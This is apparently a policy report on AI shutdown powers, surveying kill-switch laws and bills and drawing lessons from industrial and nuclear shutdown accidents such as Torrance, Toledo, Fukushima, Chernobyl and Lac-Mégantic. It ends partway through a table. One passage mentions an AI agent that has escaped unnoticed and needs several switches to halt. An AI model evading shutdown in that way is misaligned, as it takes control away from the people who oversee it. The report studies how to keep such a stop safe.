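Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. The table below lists the main stopping provisions in each of the seven and what they require after a halt.

| Instrument | Who stops what | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
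| EU AI Act (2024) | Overseers can interrupt a high-risk system; its user must suspend a risky one | Article 14 requires a safe state, undefined |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider revokes a licence within 96 hours if the licensee disables required labelling | No provision |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider stops illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | The provider corrects the fault, for example by retraining |
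| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider limits or stops a service that poses a major security threat | The provider stores the records |
| South Korea, informatization act | Government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No provision |
| South Korea, AI act (2026) | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | No provision |
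| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | Developers or agencies suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | Agencies can require a reassessment |

None of the forty sets the order in which to carry out a stop, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The 2026 Chinese measures go a little further than the others by also requiring providers to plan security for the end of a service and notify users beforehand, which at least takes into account that people may depend on it. The Korean informatization act lets the recipient of a shutdown request refuse for "good cause". Harm from the shutdown might well qualify, but the provision doesn't specify this.

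Among the company policies in the survey, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. That time would matter to an operator with a 56-minute margin. The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying or withholding a model, but Perez found nothing in them about halting one already running.

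### The case for creating the power first

None of the American bills has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before newly elected members take their seats.

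Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent in September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request, and Senator Rand Paul objected, citing risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, 2026).

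Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also list Senate bill 5417, a House bill by Representative Kean and an executive order that Newsom issued on 18 September. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch, so California may still be able to decide what condition a system should be in after its switch is used.

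Supporters can reply to these complaints about detail that the power to stop a system has to come first. No American AI law lets an official halt a running system. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions such as "controlling transportation systems", and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a model that goes rogue.

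Past incidents support this view. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases, a stop was possible but did not happen. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those. Where the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent, the technical means were more often missing. An unsafe stop would matter most in these cases, but a safe stop is also impossible if nobody has built a way to stop the system.

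Supporters can also argue that proportionate measures would keep disruption small. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow systems down or shut them off. If a criminal is misusing a model through one account, suspending that account leaves every other customer's service running. Feldgoise and colleagues give similar examples, such as blocking an internet address, but add that an agent which has escaped unnoticed may require several broader switches at once. Proportionate measures therefore help least in the worst incidents, when the fault lies in the model itself and officials want it off everywhere. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported concerns about business continuity within days of the bill's introduction.

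The third argument is that Congress can't define a safe state for every pump and should leave the details to an agency. This is largely right, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems. But those standards would be voluntary, and the rules requiring a switch would be due in only 90 days. The power to issue emergency orders doesn't depend on either, so officials could order a halt before anyone had published advice on how to do it safely. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, after a government export order, shows that this is plausible. The company restored access in stages, though no shutdown law set out those stages.

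British ministers have rejected the idea of a switch altogether. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported their refusal in September. The objection in the title, that superintelligences created in the United States would do the damage anyway, is about how far a British switch could reach, not whether using one would be safe.

Published guidance covers some of what the bills leave out. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to choose the least disruptive halt and to establish where an incident comes from, how to contact whoever controls the switch and how to verify the result. An official should also ask what the system is running and who will take over that work. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing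 AI agents, and extends it to reversing an agent's effects as well as halting its execution. That aim suits a booking or a payment better than an overheated vessel, because undoing the last command does not restore the vessel.

### How workplace law orders a stop

American workplace law has more careful rules about stopping, which cover the remaining hazard, the restart and the transition. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a federal court can order people out of a workplace where they face imminent danger of death or serious injury. The order can't exclude people who are needed to remove the danger, to keep a continuous process able to resume without a complete stop, or, if the process has to stop, to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner".

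An AI bill could include a similar exception. For example, an order might halt a model for everyone except a named list of plants, which could keep using it for an hour while their operators switched to a simpler controller. But the people who stay behind in a refinery are trained, trusted operators, while this exception would keep a suspect model running. It would be reasonable only if something independent of the model could restrict its outputs for that hour and the plant had a simpler controller to switch to. A legislature relying on the exception would have to require both the plants and the model's developer to prepare beforehand.

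## Shutdowns, trips and restarts in refineries and chemical plants

American workplace law lets people stay behind to stop a process in an orderly way because nobody can simply switch off a refinery. A large unit may run day and night for years, so its controls are set up for that steady condition and its crew is used to it. To stop the unit, the crew has to cool and often empty equipment full of hot, flammable material under pressure, and then fill and heat it again to restart. Engineers call both periods transient operations. A trip also starts a transient operation, but the crew has no time to prepare for it.

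### What changes when a plant leaves its steady state

During shutdowns, trips and restarts, temperatures and pressures leave the plant's normal operating range. Metal shrinks as it cools and swells as it warms, which strains joints and welds. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017), a study for insurers, includes eight large losses caused by pipes or other equipment failing during start-up, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses unnoticed in steady running.

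Material can also end up in unusual places. In March 2001, workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, tried to start a production unit, ran into mechanical trouble and sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic to a catch tank. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the plastic decomposed, foamed into the pipes and hardened, blocking the vent. Twelve hours after the attempted start, workers began opening the tank's cover. The trapped pressure blew it off, killing three of them.

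Protective devices may be disabled when they are needed. A trip that stops a pump when its flow is too low would also stop it during startup, so engineers provide a bypass. People can then use a bypass on the wrong equipment. At Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, in April 2004, an operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to drain another that was in full production. An interlock kept that reactor's bottom valve shut because the reactor was under pressure, and the operator overrode it with an air hose provided for emergencies. The escaping gas exploded and killed five workers. Clarke (2022) notes in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that neither of the plant's hazard studies had covered cleaning.

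During a transient, such as a startup or shutdown, people do much of the work that automatic controllers do in steady running. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a bulletin from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety, warns of manual valves in the wrong position, inexact instructions, and tired crews under pressure to resume production. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in June 2013, someone opened the hot-water valves on a standby heat exchanger while the valves on its propane side were shut. The exchanger should have held only nitrogen, but propane had got in during its 16 months out of use. The propane heated up with no room to expand, and the exchanger burst about three minutes later, killing two people. Clarke reports that the plant had no written procedure for switching exchangers.

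The crew may also have little practice. Clarke observes that better control systems let operators work for years without meeting a transient or an emergency, so making a plant more reliable can leave its crew with less experience to draw on when it stops. In August 2008, operators at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia restarted a pesticide unit after a long outage, with too little training on its new control system. A runaway reaction caused an explosion that killed two people.

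A plant can still be dangerous weeks after a shutdown. In 2002, First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, shut down a distillation column and left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaked through closed manual valves and slowly heated the chemical, which exploded after five weeks and injured three workers. The heat came from outside the column, so properly sealing the steam line would have removed the hazard, whereas no valve can shut off the decay heat that nuclear fuel produces after a reactor stops.

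### Two much-quoted figures

A CSB safety digest describes these accidents at Augusta, Pascagoula and Bayer. It reports that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. It also reports that 50 per cent of them happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, but both figures are older and less exact than they appear.

According to the digest's footnote, the "five times" figure comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which took it from a list of large property losses that the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan published in 1992. The figure therefore describes expensive accidents from more than thirty years ago. Krembs and Connolly (1990), in *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, analysed data from an earlier edition of the same list, covering the 150 largest losses in the thirty years to January 1989. They found that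 36 (24 per cent) happened outside normal operation, a category that included maintenance as well as start-ups and shutdowns.

The "half" figure has changed in the retelling. The digest attributes it to a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry, which Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* calls "a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil". The source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, about a method for reviewing written procedures. They took the figure from 1998 papers by the consultant I. M. Duguid, rather than counting incidents themselves. Duguid's papers covered the chemical and petrochemical industries as well as oil.

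*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) contains a later version of that database. Of 1,000 major incidents, 45 per cent happened when the plant was not in normal operation, and the share ranged from 37 to 50 per cent in different periods. "About half" is therefore a fair summary, but the category includes start-ups, shutdowns, maintenance and abnormal operation, so the figure can't show how many incidents involved stopping or starting.

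Converting a share of incidents into a rate also requires the share of time that plants spend in transients. Ostrowski and Keim put it at less than 10 per cent for a typical plant. Suppose it is exactly 10 per cent and half of all incidents occur in transients. The incident rate in transients is then 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times the plant's overall average, which is nine times the rate in normal operation (0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 times the average). This ratio depends heavily on the assumed share of time, as the table shows for the three shares of incidents above.

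| Time in transients | Rate ratio if 24% of incidents occur then | If 45% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.4 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4 |

Neither Duguid's 2008 paper nor Krembs and Connolly report operating hours. Krembs and Connolly say only, as an illustration, that a unit may run for three years and then shut down for a few weeks. If that means four weeks in every 160, their 24 per cent implies a rate about 12 times higher outside normal operation than during it. If units spent 6 per cent of their time outside normal operation, the ratio would be about five.

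These figures are also hard to use when deciding whether to stop. Krembs and Connolly mention that in some cases operators had noticed a leak or a fault and were already shutting the plant down when the accident happened. Such accidents count as losses outside normal operation, although carrying on might have been worse. The ratios give the danger per hour, but someone deciding whether to stop needs the danger per stop and restart. Working that out would require counting the stops that ended well, which none of these studies did.

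### Counting start-ups, shutdowns and trips separately

Jarvis and Goddard do separate the kinds of transient. They examined 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each costing more than $50 million, and recorded what each plant was doing at the time. Their combined figures are as follows.

| What the plant was doing | Losses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 36 |
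| Maintenance | 17 |
| Start-up | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| Other infrequent operations | 2 |
| Responding to a failure of power, steam or cooling water | 6 |
| Responding to an equipment trip | 2 |
| Other abnormal conditions, such as a blockage | 9 |

Start-ups account for 19 of these losses and planned shutdowns for none. Plants start up about as often as they stop, so a larger number of start-ups can't explain the difference. Trips and failed utilities together account for eight, and some of those may have been caused more by the original failure than by the stop. On this evidence, restart risk is considerably larger than transition risk. But stopping a plant still exposes it to restart risk, because almost every halt leads to a restart. The table doesn't show how many of the 19 start-ups followed a trip.

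Jarvis and Goddard warn against treating their numbers as detailed statistics, and the $50 million threshold leaves out accidents that killed people without destroying much property. Clarke reviewed a longer list of 140 losses, but the percentages in that paper come from a 2016 version of the same analysis, so they don't independently confirm it. According to the CCPS bulletin, only three of the 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during start-up of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

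*Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) reviews more than 50 incidents from start-ups and shutdowns. In these incidents, equipment failed to perform as expected, written procedures did not work as planned, and people then made quick decisions without properly understanding the hazards. Vaughen concludes that in many cases better maintenance or a check of the plant's readiness before restarting could have reduced the risk. Because the review includes only incidents from start-ups and shutdowns, it can't show whether these periods are more dangerous than normal running.

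Vaughen distinguishes ten kinds of start-up and shutdown. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, which Vaughen helped to write, separates emergency shutdowns that end in the plant's normal idle state from those that end in some other safe state. The second kind needs particular care because the crew may know much less about the condition the plant is in after the stop.

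### Torrance: a standby state that did not hold

The ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, had an emergency shutdown of this second kind. Its fluid catalytic cracker used a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into petrol. The catalyst circulated between a reactor full of oil vapour and a regenerator, where air burned deposits off the powder. Valves in the connecting pipes kept the vapour and the air apart. Exhaust from the regenerator passed through an electrostatic precipitator, a dust collector whose charged plates spark in normal use.

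In February 2015, an expander at ExxonMobil's Torrance refinery, a turbine driven by exhaust gas, began to vibrate, and cleaning its blades helped for only a few days. At 12:50 p.m. on 16 February, the vibration reached its limit and the control system tripped the unit. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the trip put the unit into a standby state that the company called "Safe Park". The oil feed and the air blower stopped, the valves between the two sides of the unit closed, and steam flowed into the reactor. Oil kept circulating in the distillation column next to the reactor, and the precipitator stayed on.

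Two barriers were supposed to keep oil vapour away from the sparks. Catalyst would pile up on a closed valve below the reactor and plug the pipe. The steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column, so that vapour couldn't flow back. But over six years, the abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve. The catalyst drained through this gap within minutes of the trip, leaving the steam as the only barrier.

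Managers wanted to open the expander to find out why it would not restart. They reused an exception to the refinery's safety rules that engineers had written for a similar job in 2012, without checking that conditions were the same. The exception set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, which nobody had supported with a calculation. One operator told the CSB they had asked, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" The supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

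On Wednesday morning, steam escaping from an open joint near the expander kept maintenance workers from sealing the joint, so the control room cut the steam to the reactor's main inlet pipe from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour, still well above the written minimum. In 2012 a similar flow had caused no trouble, because the catalyst plug was in place and the pressure in the column was about half as high. This time a leaking heat exchanger had raised the column's pressure. Oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48 a.m., 44 hours after the trip. Four contractors hurt themselves as they fled. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

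The trip operated as designed, and the transition to Safe Park caused no explosion, but Safe Park was safe only while its barriers worked. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for staying in it, so no rule specified the lowest safe pressure difference or required a full shutdown when a barrier failed. The crew measured steam flow instead of the pressure difference, and knew that the valve was closed but not whether any catalyst lay on top of it. Meeting notes from the morning of the explosion show that a manager had questioned whether the leaking valve invalidated the exception.

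The CSB gives four reasons why the company did not shut the unit down completely when it learned of the leak:

- Restarting from Safe Park was quicker than restarting from a full shutdown.
- The company believed that a full shutdown, as an unusual operation, could expose its staff to greater hazards.
- Nobody had analysed the danger of relying on steam alone.
- No procedure required a shutdown.

The second reason has some merit, because this section's argument about the danger of transitions also applies to shutting down. A complete shutdown would have carried some transition risk and required a longer restart. But the company never compared that risk with the risk of remaining in standby with one barrier gone and the other untested. A general figure for the danger of transients could not settle the question, because it is measured against normal operation, and by then only steam was separating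 the oil, air and sparks in the unit. The company could also have made the standby safer by inserting a metal plate between the column and the reactor.

Ostrowski and Keim reported in 2010 that more than 90 per cent of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had finished a first review of their transient procedures. Five years later, the company's Torrance refinery still had no procedure for Safe Park. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the refinery's next owner wrote one, confirmed the steam and catalyst barriers, and changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the air blower stops.

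### Toledo: one unit stopped while its neighbour ran on

In 2022, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, the crew stopped one unit and kept running the unit that fed it. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to the evening of 19 September, when water began to collect in a drum on the crude oil unit. The water overflowed into the naphtha, a light, flammable liquid that the crude unit sends to other parts of the refinery. By about 7 a.m. the next day, the disturbance had raised downstream pressure enough to open two relief valves. The pipes shook, a small drain line broke off, and naphtha escaped but did not catch fire.

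Operators made an emergency shutdown of the leaking hydrotreater and bypassed a gas plant connected to it. The crude unit kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to storage. The crude unit was unstable for much of the day, with repeated losses of cooling and 11 episodes of excess pressure. Just before 5 p.m., the crew removed all the light crude from its feed, which caused another upset and made the liquid in the drum rise quickly.

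To lower the level, a control-room operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to a tower in the bypassed gas plant, which was then handling only gas. The tower filled up and overflowed into a second drum, which normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Control-room staff radioed the workers outside to "drain it as fast as you guys can". Two of them, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and both men died. The day's events caused about $597 million in damage, including lost use of the plant.

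The CSB names the release of naphtha onto the ground as the cause. It lists the failure to shut down or go into "hot circulation" as one of five contributing factors. In hot circulation, a unit keeps hot oil moving inside it but stops making products, so it is not fully shut down. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* refers to a failure to do either "in time to prevent the fatal incident". The other factors include weak protection against overflow, poor procedures for abnormal situations and a flood of alarms.

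Stopping the crude unit during the day would very probably have prevented these deaths by cutting off the naphtha at its source. An automatic device to keep the tower from overfilling, or a safe way to drain the fuel-gas drum, could also have been enough. The crude unit's troubles followed from the shutdown of the hydrotreater. The crew had good reason to shut it down because it was leaking, but doing so removed an outlet that the crude unit relied on. The CSB now wants the refinery's policy to include a plan for running the crude unit while the hydrotreater is down, and guidance on when a situation has become too difficult to manage.

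The best time to stop was probably in the morning, because the risks of shutting down and of continuing both grew during the day. The control system recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes, and more than ten in that time is too many for a person to handle. By evening, an overloaded crew would have had to manage a complicated transient to shut down a crude unit, and one of the two control-room operators had less than a month's experience of working alone in the control room.

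Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators who shut down a unit because the situation has become too unclear. Toledo's owner has since taken a step in that direction with a new procedure, described in CSB's *Board Action Report*, that gives employees authority to stop unsafe work. The procedure includes abnormal situations among its examples, and staff and contractors receive training.

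### Why plants still install trips

Stopping and restarting a plant are dangerous, but plants let a machine start a shutdown without anyone's approval because an automatic trip can act within seconds and does not depend on a tired operator noticing one alarm among thousands. A typical safety instrumented system cuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure inside goes above a limit.

Such a system can fail in two ways. It may do nothing when the pressure is too high, or it may stop a healthy plant because a sensor is faulty, which engineers call a false or spurious trip. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail to act when needed. The best performance within the lowest grade is one failure in 100 "demands", or occasions when the plant needs the trip.

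To compare the two kinds of failure, suppose a vessel has 0.1 real demands a year, or one every ten years, and half of them would become major accidents if nothing intervened. Without a trip, the vessel would have 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 major accidents a year, or one every 20 years.

Suppose the plant then adds a trip that fails once in 100 demands and falsely stops the plant once every two years on average. Suppose also that one in 1,000 stop-and-restart cycles causes a major accident.

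| Source of major accidents | Without a trip | With a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Real demands that nothing stops | 0.05 a year | 0.0005 a year |
| Stopping and restarting after real demands | 0 | 0.0001 a year |
| Stopping and restarting after false trips | 0 | 0.0005 a year |
| Total | 0.05 a year | 0.0011 a year |

The trip cuts the risk by a factor of about 45, to roughly one accident in 900 years. Yet 55 per cent of the remaining risk comes from stopping and restarting, and most of that comes from unnecessary stops. Someone studying accidents at plants like this would find that many happened during stops and restarts, and could wrongly conclude that the trips were making the plants more dangerous, because the accidents that the trips prevented would not appear in the data.

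In this example, stopping the plant is about 80 times safer than overriding the trip, even though five trips out of six are false and an operator who knew that might be tempted to override the next one. If the plant carries on, the chance of a major accident is about one in 12, because there is a one-in-six chance that the danger is real and a one-in-two chance that a real danger becomes an accident. Stopping carries one chance in 1,000. Overriding the trip would be as safe as stopping only if stopping caused an accident about once in 12 times.

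Reducing false trips is still worthwhile. Cutting them to a tenth would lower the total risk from 0.0011 to 0.00065 accidents a year, as would making the trip ten times more reliable when needed. Engineers often improve both by fitting three sensors and stopping the plant only when at least two show that the pressure is too high, so one faulty sensor can't stop the plant. If each sensor misses one demand in 100 and they fail independently, two or more will miss the same demand only about three times in 10,000. Real sensors often share causes of failure, such as the same calibration mistake, so the actual gain is smaller.

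False trips also tempt crews to switch the protection off. Suppose the crew in the example bypasses the trip for 5 per cent of the year, or about 18 days. During that time the risk returns to its unprotected level, which more than triples the yearly total, to about 0.0035. If those days fall during start-ups, when real demands are more likely, the increase will be larger. The CSB's digest warns plants not to bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a start-up or shutdown.

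The remaining risk depends a good deal on what the crew does after the trip. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), the conference version of Vaughen's review, suggests checking whether the emergency shutdown damaged equipment, whether it left the plant in a different safe state than a normal shutdown would, and whether the restart needs a different procedure. At Torrance, operators tried four times to restart the expander before anyone planned to look inside it.

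## Hazards that outlast the stop: nuclear reactors and the Lac-Mégantic train

The standby state at Torrance failed because its barriers had worn out. A well-maintained system can also become dangerous after a stop if part of it still produces heat or is free to move, and the stop has shut down whatever removed the heat or prevented the movement. Anyone planning a halt therefore needs to know which hazards the running system controls and what will control them afterwards. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the cooling system removes heat that the fuel keeps producing even after the reactor is shut down.

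### Why a stopped reactor stays hot

A reactor makes most of its heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can end this chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a scram.

The fragments of the split nuclei are unstable, however, and release heat as they decay. Each kind decays at a fixed rate that the operators cannot change. In a reactor that has run for a long time, this decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown. It falls quickly while the short-lived fragments disappear, then more and more slowly.

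In 1948, the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation that engineers still use for quick estimates:

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

Here *P* is the decay heat, *P*₀ is the reactor's power before the stop, *t* is the number of seconds since the stop, and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. Raising a number to the power −0.2 means dividing 1 by the number's fifth root. The second term is there because a core that has run only briefly contains fewer long-lived fragments.

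For a core that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, *T* is about 31.5 million seconds and the second term stays close to 0.032. Ten seconds after shutdown, the first term is 0.631, so the heat output is 0.066 × (0.631 − 0.032) = 0.040, or 4 per cent of full power. The last column of the table shows how much water, already at boiling point, that heat would turn to steam at ordinary pressure.

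| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW | 190 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW | 23 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 7.6 MW | 12 tonnes an hour |

These figures are rough. Some textbooks use 0.062 instead of 0.066, and the formula leaves out the few fissions that continue for some minutes after the rods go in, so the true output at ten seconds is higher. The slow decline matters more than the exact numbers. The heat falls by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day. Over that day the core could boil away about 740 tonnes of water, and if nobody replaces it, the fuel eventually dries out and melts.

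### Fukushima Daiichi: a successful stop without cooling

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude-9 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running, and all three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the station off from the grid. Emergency diesel generators powered the cooling systems until a tsunami arrived about fifty minutes later and flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and many of the batteries.

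By then Unit 1 was producing roughly 15 megawatts by the Way-Wigner formula, compared with 1,380 megawatts at full power. Its core began to melt that evening. The cooling pumps in Units 2 and 3, driven by the reactors' own steam, ran for one and a half to three days before they failed and those cores melted too. Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

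Stopping the reactors was still the right decision. At full power they would have produced about a hundred times as much heat, and the flood would have destroyed them much faster. But stopping them also meant that the station no longer generated electricity that could run its own cooling pumps. After that, it was in a safe state only as long as the grid, the diesel generators or the batteries lasted, and one earthquake and its tsunami disabled nearly all of them. A single air-cooled diesel generator on higher ground survived, and operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6, which had been out of service that day.

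### Chernobyl: a shutdown that first added power

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 happened during a test of backup electricity for when the plant lost its outside supply. Operators at Unit 4 wanted to find out whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could still drive some of the reactor's cooling pumps. During the test they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

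The Soviet government's first account of Chernobyl blamed the operators almost entirely. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a revised report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, put much more weight on the reactor's design, including the rods that were supposed to stop it.

The explanation depends on reactivity, which is positive when the chain reaction grows and negative when it dies away. The Chernobyl reactor, a Soviet type known as the RBMK, used graphite to slow its neutrons so that they would split more uranium, and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so replacing it with steam or graphite anywhere in the core raised reactivity.

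This made boiling dangerous, because more power produced more steam, which raised reactivity and so produced still more power. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal operation, but not on the night of the test.

It also created a fault in the control rods. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, so that when operators pulled the absorber out, graphite filled the space instead of water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the absorber entered at the top, but the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. This raised reactivity in the lower part of the core before the absorber could get there, which engineers call the "positive scram" effect.

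The size of the effect depended on the state of the core, which the preparations for the test had made unusually bad. The operators could not reach the planned 700 megawatts of heat and went ahead at 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up, and they had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep the reaction going. The xenon was most concentrated in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves behaved almost like two separate reactors, and power could surge at the bottom alone. The cooling water was also entering the core close to its boiling point, and its flow was falling as the test turbine slowed.

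According to a chronology in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. At a steady speed they would have travelled 1.25 metres in a little over three seconds, so the graphite would have been pushing out the last of the water at about the time the alarms came on. The operating log for 1:24 recorded severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

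The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the rods started the surge. Some analysts think the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water could have set off the boiling by themselves. The IAEA report concludes that nobody knows for certain what began the surge, and that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". It adds that which weakness acted first matters less than the fact that this one existed and could have caused the accident.

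Shutting down the Chernobyl reactor at the start of the test might well have destroyed it slightly sooner, because the same rods would have entered the core under much the same conditions as in the later shutdown. The operators had blocked an automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down at that point, and the advisory group's 1986 report claimed that the trip would have saved it. INSAG-7 withdrew the claim. With the core in that state, a fast shutdown and continued operation were both extremely dangerous.

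The operators could have avoided the dilemma by keeping enough rods partly inserted, where even a small movement would have reduced reactivity at once. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core, but the staff thought the limit was there to help them balance power across the core. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result, and became unreliable during the test. Even a correct figure would not have been a complete safeguard, because it didn't show where the rods were.

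While the reactor was running, the water below each control rod helped hold the reaction at the bottom of the core in check, and the shutdown began by removing that water. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to correct the design, but he did not, and nobody adopted the limits he had proposed on withdrawing rods completely. Apparently, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never arise.

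After the accident, Soviet engineers changed both the rods and the core. The IAEA's advisory group lists the following measures, which it reports on the word of Soviet officials:

- New rods have a longer absorbing section and leave no column of water near the bottom of the core.
- The rods go in fully in 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate set of 24 fast rods can, in under 2.5 seconds, outweigh the reactivity that a complete loss of cooling water would add.
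- Up to 90 fixed absorbers, together with more enriched fuel, weaken the effect of steam on reactivity.
- Operators may not run the reactor steadily below 700 megawatts of heat, and they need two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

By 1992, according to the same officials, the new absorbers and fuel had raised the equivalent number of rods kept in the core to between 43 and 48, above the old minimum of 15. Ordinary operation was therefore much further from the state in which a scram is dangerous.

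### Lac-Mégantic: a stop that let the brakes leak away

At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, the people who shut down the locomotive followed their instructions, and the danger came from the train behind it, not the locomotive itself. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the events almost to the second from the locomotive's recorder.

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train on a downhill slope at Nantes, about seven miles from the town. It had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Three kinds of brake could hold it:

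- Hand brakes, which a person tightens with a wheel, press the brake shoes on mechanically and need no air.
- The locomotives' "independent" brakes need air pressure to stay on. A compressor on a running locomotive supplies it.
- The automatic brakes act on every car when pressure drops in a pipe running the length of the train. A sudden break in the pipe therefore applies them.

The engineer set seven hand brakes, shut down four of the locomotives and released the automatic brakes. He then tested the hand brakes but left the independent brakes on, so he could not tell from the test that the hand brakes were too weak. He left the lead locomotive running, although it was smoking heavily, and went to a hotel.

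Shortly afterwards the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down with its emergency fuel cut-off at 11:58 p.m. and switched off its electrical breakers, in keeping with railway instructions. This put out the fire but also stopped the train's last running compressor, and air began to leak from the brake system.

| Braking force, in pounds | Before the shutdown | When the train began to roll |
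|---|---|---|
| Seven hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent air brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 | 146,700 |

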